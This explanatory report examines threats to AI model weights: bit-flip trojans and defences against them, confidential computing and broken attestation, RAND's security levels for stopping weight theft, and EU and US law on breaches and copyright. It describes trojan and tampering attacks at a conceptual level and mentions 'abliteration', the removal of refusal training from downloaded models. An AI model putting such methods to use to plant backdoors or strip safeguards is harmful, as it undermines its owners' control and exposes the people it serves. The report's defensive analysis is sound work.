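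OneFlip shows why randomly shuffling the features might work against a trojan. ResNet-18's last layer has 512 features, and the attack needs to change the weight of one particular feature. After a shuffle, the chance that this feature is still in its old place is 1 in 512, so a flip there would most likely change the weight of a feature that the trigger doesn't activate.

Shuffling turns a planned attack into a random one, which is a good defence only if random flips do little harm. That is usually true of 8-bit weights, but in *GPUHammer* random flips ruined models with 16-bit weights. Even with 8-bit weights, Gongye and colleagues found that accuracy sometimes fell sharply because a random flip hit an important bit. Shuffling also moves a damaged weight without repairing it. Gongye and colleagues therefore added a monitor that regularly runs the model on one of 20 stored images and compares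 its scores with the original ones. If the average difference grows too large, the program reloads the model from disk, which takes about 0.2 seconds for ResNet-18. A trojan that hardly changes ordinary answers could escape this monitor.

*ObfusBFA* inserts padding at random places. In a model, the padding is extra neurons with zero weights or layers that pass their input on unchanged, and in program code it is instructions that do nothing. The threat model fits a theft well because it assumes the attacker knows the original weights and how the defence works but can't see the altered copy.

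In the tests on program code, flipping the bits that had been dangerous in the original no longer lowered accuracy. When the attackers also flipped bits near each old position, the programs crashed or stalled more often but didn't become less accurate. Generating a new arrangement took less than a second. Instructions follow different patterns from weights, so these results are only indirect evidence about a stolen map of weights.

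Another defense moves the data inside the memory. *DNN-Defender* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) swaps memory rows to keep the most important bits away from the hammering. The researchers report that chosen flips then did no more damage than random ones, and that the swapping didn't reduce the model's accuracy. A hospital couldn't add this defense by changing its model, because the memory has to support the swaps.

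All of these methods depend on hiding the current arrangement. An attacker who can read the running model's memory can make a new list of bits to flip, and CoarseHammer doesn't need a list of exact bits.

### Encrypted memory and confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to keep a running program's data secret even from the machine's administrator. The processor encrypts the program's memory and decrypts the data only inside the chip. Before sending its weights to a rented server, the hospital can request an attestation, a signed report that identifies the server's hardware and software.

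Nvidia's H100, a data-centre card, extends this to graphics processors. It encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the card, and detects changes made on the way. It also blocks other programs from reading the card's own memory, though it doesn't encrypt that memory. These protections can prevent the theft of weights from a running machine, but they can't stop an intruder with an engineer's password from downloading the original file.

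Memory encryption hides the weights but does not by itself detect changes to them. It usually works on blocks of 16 bytes, and flipping a single encrypted bit scrambles the whole block when the processor decrypts it. The attacker can no longer choose a weight's new value, so a planned trojan should fail.

However, encryption may make things easier for an attacker who only wants to ruin the model. Flipping one encrypted bit scrambles a block of four 32-bit weights, giving each weight a 50% chance of having its top exponent bit set to 1. Since that bit is dangerous in almost half of VGG16's weights, a random flip in encrypted memory would, by a rough estimate, do serious damage about 68% of the time. Without encryption, Hong and colleagues put the figure at 1.3% or more.

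A stored check code lets the processor detect an altered block of memory and refuse to use it. Intel's TDX, a confidential-computing system for main processors, can add these codes to memory, whereas AMD's SEV-SNP relies on encryption and access rules. Even with a check code, an attacker may be able to stop the model from running.

Attestation has also failed. *TEE.fail* (2025) recovered the secret keys that sign attestations by placing a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. An attacker with those keys could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, including one that uses Nvidia's confidential mode, and the owner might then send it the weights. The attack requires physical access, so it matters more to an owner who doesn't trust the data centre than to one worried about other customers.

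### Defences against the two harms

| Defence | Useful after a theft? | Effect on training-data leakage | Effect on bit-flip attacks | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | No | Limits what the weights reveal about each example | None | Lower accuracy, especially with little data |
| Removing duplicates | No | Reduces memorisation | None | No guarantee for a single record |
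| Unlearning | Only against later thefts | Can protect deleted records | None intended | Comparing old and new weights may expose the deleted data |
| Checksums and hashes | Yes | None | Detect changed weights | Short signatures can be matched; an attacker in control of the machine can fake the result |
| Range limits | Yes | None | Limit extreme errors | Little benefit for many 8-bit models |
| BitShield | Yes | None | Stopped about 92.5% of weight-based attacks in simulation | Not tested on quantised models or hidden trojans |
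| Rotated Robustness | Yes | None | Raises the number of flips needed | Leaves normalisation weights and scale factors exposed |
| Secret shuffling or padding | Yes | None | Makes a stolen list of bits miss | Fails if random flips are harmful or the attacker can read the new arrangement |
| Further training | Perhaps | None for the stolen copy | May make the list outdated | Some damaging bits survive it |
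| Training from scratch | Yes | None for the stolen copy | Should make the list useless | Expensive; doesn't stop CoarseHammer |
| Confidential computing | Only against later thefts | Can prevent theft from a running machine | Prevents precise changes where memory is encrypted | Needs check codes to detect flips; physical attacks have broken attestation |

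## Who is exposed, and what follows in law and policy?

Small models trained on private records and run on shared machines are the most exposed to both attacks. A thief who takes a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, gains far more from using it than from searching it for training data or choosing bits to flip. European regulators accept that weights can contain personal data, so the theft of a hospital's model can be a data breach even if no patient files are taken. Courts in Munich and London have disagreed on whether weights can be a copy of a song or a photograph. Most rules about weights cover theft, and only a few also cover tampering.

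### Four kinds of deployment

When a company puts a model in a camera or a car, anyone who buys the product can attack the hardware for as long as they like. If the weights file is unencrypted, they can copy it exactly. Otherwise, they may recover an approximate copy by measuring the chip's power use. But a product's training set is usually large, which makes any one example hard to recover, and errors in the copy make it harder still. The risk of leaking training data is greater if the device keeps learning from its owner. A phone keyboard that adapts to one person's messages has a tiny, private training set, although a thief who can read the phone's storage could probably read the messages too.

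Flipping bits in a device the thief already holds only damages the thief's own property. To attack somebody else's car, the thief would need to run a program on that car's computer. Buying one car helps with planning the attack, because the manufacturer probably ships the same weights in every car of that model. The same list of target bits would work for all of those cars until a software update changed the weights, though the weak memory cells would differ from car to car.

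The hospital would be more exposed if it fine-tuned a public model on a few hundred scans and ran it on a rented graphics card shared with other customers. Reconstruction works best on small training sets, and an intruder could copy a small file in seconds. A bit-flip attacker could gain access to the same card by becoming another customer, although with so few weak cells, the attacker would be much more likely to wreck the classifier than to plant a trojan in it. The hospital could avoid much of this risk by renting a whole card.

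A frontier developer that uses dedicated servers doesn't let outsiders run programs on the machines that hold its model, so a bit-flip attacker would have to break in first, and by then would have easier ways to do harm. The developer also runs many copies of the model, so a flip in one server's memory affects only the users whose questions go to the copy on that server.

The risk of data leakage from a frontier model depends on whose data it is. Language models have memorised a good deal of famous text, but a private letter that appeared once in an enormous training set is unlikely to leak. The US research organisation RAND notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a thief could get much of it elsewhere. The main exceptions are data that developers keep secret, such as alignment data,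 and customers' records used for fine-tuning.

An attacker doesn't need to steal a model whose weights are public. If the developer trained it on private data, anyone can search the weights for that data, and the developer can't recall the copies. A company that runs a public model also needs its own copy to give correct answers, and an attacker can plan bit flips against it using an exact duplicate. RAND's view that securing particular copies of a public model no longer has any value is therefore right only about secrecy.

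Many companies are in this position. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the US economy already use Chinese models with public weights, and that much of this use is hard to track. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the owner of the coding tool Cursor. An attacker would have to find out which model a company runs and then get a program onto the same machine. It would probably be easier to publish a version of the model with a trojan in it and wait for companies to download it. A company that fine-tunes a public model on private records and keeps the result secret faces the same risk of leakage as the hospital.

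The ratings in the table are rough, because they combine results from separate experiments on different models and machines.

| Deployment | What the thief gains | What the thief still needs | Data leakage | Bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device in the user's hands | An exact or approximate copy, and target bits that fit every identical device | For flips, a program running on someone else's device | Low to moderate; higher if the device learns from its owner | Low |
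| Small private model on a shared cloud GPU | An exact copy of a model trained on few examples | For leakage, a way to recognise real records; for flips, a vulnerable card and well-placed weak cells | High | Moderate for wrecking the model, low for a trojan |
| Frontier model on dedicated servers | A very capable model, free of its owner's controls | Powerful hardware to run it; for flips, a second break-in | Low for most private records; higher for famous texts and secret training sets | Low |
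| Public weights | Nothing that a download doesn't give | For flips, knowledge of who runs the model and a program on their machine | Theft adds nothing | Depends on the machine, but planning needs no theft |

### Why theft of a frontier model worries governments

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They focused on weights because a thief gets the result of an expensive training run for almost nothing. They cite estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and that generating 1,000 tokens with a similar model costs less than half a cent. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

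The thief also escapes the owner's filters and monitoring. People who download public models can remove the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, a process called abliteration. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face brings up more than 8,000 models. Someone with stolen weights could do the same to a frontier model and then use it for cyberattacks or to help develop weapons, which is a much more serious danger than exposing some memorised text.

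The hospital's priorities are the reverse. A thief can do little harm by using a tumour classifier, so the patients' privacy and the accuracy of the copy the hospital runs matter most.

Members of the US Congress have also focused on theft. On 30 April 2026, Senator Banks (2026) published letters asking the heads of nine companies whether they could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had policies for telling the government about security threats. In the autumn, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to the companies' weights, and for details of their defences. According to Alper, Khanna warned that theft by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity, and that theft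 by China could wipe out the US lead in AI with a single click. Even full answers to these questions might not show whether the companies check their running models for tampering.

RAND describes five levels of security, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. Some of the measures work well only because frontier models are so large. For SL4, RAND recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the owner stores the weights. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy out a one-terabyte model, but only 11 seconds to copy out the hospital's 11-megabyte classifier.

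RAND calls a model's integrity and availability important but leaves them out of its analysis. Some of its measures would still help protect them. SL3 includes frequently comparing a system with a trusted baseline, called a gold image, and SL4 adds confidential computing where it is available. The comparison would miss flipped bits unless it covered the weights in memory.

Some developers may be well short of the higher security levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, says that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. According to SecurityWeek, RAND thinks current methods probably can't secure future models that have to interact with the internet. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by other researchers, begins to turn the top level into detailed requirements for data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026)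 applies the same approach to the know-how behind models. RAND considers this know-how harder to protect than weights because it is spread across documents, code and people's heads, and someone can give away an insight in a short conversation.

### Can weights be personal data?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board accepts that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters as mathematical objects, even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. It considers a model anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out is insignificant for every person in the training data. Authorities must judge each model separately, considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the owner or anyone else.

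This test covers more than the answers an ordinary user might get. The board's definition of extraction includes deducing data from the model itself with little or no use of its query interface, which is what a reconstruction attack does. Authorities should also consider outsiders who might obtain the model without permission. The board recognises that controls on a model's outputs may do nothing to stop someone with direct access. The hospital therefore can't call its letter-writing model anonymous just because its online service removes patient numbers from the replies.

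An owner can support a claim of anonymity by showing that it used differential privacy or tested the model against known attacks. The board adds that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. It also suggests documenting the ratio of training data to parameters. By that measure, a hospital that fine-tuned a large network on 500 scans would find its claim harder to support than one that trained a small network on 10,000.

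### When would a theft be a notifiable breach?

Under the GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law, a personal data breach includes a security failure that gives someone unauthorised access to personal data. The organisation responsible for the data must notify its national authority within 72 hours of learning about the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must usually tell the people affected as well. A company that hosts the model on the hospital's behalf must inform the hospital without undue delay.

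If the stolen model is anonymous, its theft is not a breach of personal data. Otherwise the hospital has to notify the authority unless it can show that the risk is low. An assessment made before the theft may no longer be enough. The EDPB allows authorities to expect different levels of testing for a model that only employees can use and for a public one. A theft largely removes that difference, because an outsider now has the model.

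The hospital would probably have to report the theft of the letter-writing model. The letters contain health information, the training set is small, and the thief might extract a name together with a diagnosis. The duty to report would apply even without proof that anyone had done so, because it depends on the risk.

A classifier trained on 10,000 scans is a harder case. The thief is unlikely to reconstruct many of them, and a scan without a name may not identify anyone unless the thief has other records to match it with. But membership inference could show that a particular person was a patient. The hospital would have a much better argument for not notifying if it had trained the classifier with strong differential privacy, or if the thief had taken an encrypted file without the key.

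Three days is little time to settle a question that researchers still find difficult. The GDPR allows an organisation to notify first and supply details later, which is the safer choice when the evidence is unclear. The hospital could also run extraction tests before deploying a model, so it already has some idea of what a thief could recover.

### Lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

Copyright law raises a similar question, which is whether weights that can reproduce a work are themselves a copy of it.

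GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training. On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained unlawful copies of the lyrics. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the judges found that simple requests, such as asking for a song's chorus, produced text nearly identical to the original lyrics, and that the lyrics were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. They held that fixing a text as numerical probabilities is still copying it, and that GEMA didn't have to identify which part of the model held which song. OpenAI argued that its use fell under the EU copyright exception for text and data mining. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* explains that the judges read this exception as covering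 temporary analysis but not lasting copies inside a model.

OpenAI is appealing. It says its models learn statistical relationships and store no copies that anyone could simply retrieve, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten von Reinhard Mey* (2026). But those relationships can amount to a copy. If a model gives each of a passage's 50 tokens a probability of 99.9%, it will reproduce the whole passage about 95% of the time. It is harder to decide how likely a model must be to produce a text before its weights count as a copy. OpenAI's models produced the lyrics in response to simple requests, whereas researchers studying memorised books counted passages that a model would produce only once in 1,000 tries.

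A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided a case about Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. Getty Images, a photograph agency, argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that the company had brought into the UK. According to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*, the judge held that an infringing copy must at some time have contained or stored the work, and that this model had not.

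The judge didn't have to decide whether Stability AI had broken the law by copying photographs during training, because Getty had dropped that claim. It did so because the evidence suggested that all the training took place outside the UK, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026.

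Rath (2026) reports in *Gericht stärkt Urheberrecht gegen KI-Musikfirma* that the Munich court ruled for GEMA again in July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno, which must pay damages. The judges compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which also lose some of the original, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The comparison works well for a song that the model reproduces on request, but less well for one that appears only occasionally, because a JPEG file gives the same picture every time somebody opens it.

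According to The Freelance, the Suno ruling directly contradicts the London one. The rulings may also differ partly because the models do. The judges in the OpenAI case had nearly identical lyrics in front of them, and the book study shows that a model can memorise one work almost completely and another hardly at all. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. A ruling about responses wouldn't necessarily settle whether the weights are copies.

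If the Munich view prevails, anyone who copies a stolen model that has memorised a song also copies the song, so the songwriter might have a claim against them as well as against the developer. But the copyright rulings don't determine whether weights contain personal data. A paraphrase of a patient's letter with the correct name and diagnosis would reveal personal data even if almost none of its sentences matched the original.

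### Duties to protect weights and running models

The GDPR requires organisations to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the systems they use to process personal data, with measures that suit the risk. The hospital's classifier processes patients' scans, so this duty covers the running model whether or not its weights count as personal data. But the hospital has to decide for itself which checks are appropriate.

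Article 15 of the EU's AI Act has a more specific rule for high-risk systems, which would probably include a tumour classifier. Once this rule applies, developers must make such systems resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change their outputs or performance. The article mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but not memory faults. Its general wording still seems broad enough to include a bit-flip attack. The act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers, published in 2025, concentrates on theft and unauthorised access or release.

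California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers tampering more explicitly. Large frontier developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification and transfer, but they can choose their own methods. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but theft or modification of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft might therefore not have to report it until someone was harmed. The act doesn't apply to a model as small as the hospital's.

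In 2024, RAND found that AI companies' safety frameworks tied security to a model's capabilities but didn't yet contain concrete plans. Some companies have since given more detail. In May 2025, Anthropic announced protections for Claude Opus 4 that included limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights. These limits make theft harder but do nothing against bit flips. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's security levels, which are also designed to prevent theft.

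Regulators could address tampering by requiring owners of high-risk models to compare the running weights with a trusted copy and investigate unusual numbers of memory errors. These checks would be cheap for a small classifier, but a frontier developer would probably do more good by spending the money on preventing theft.
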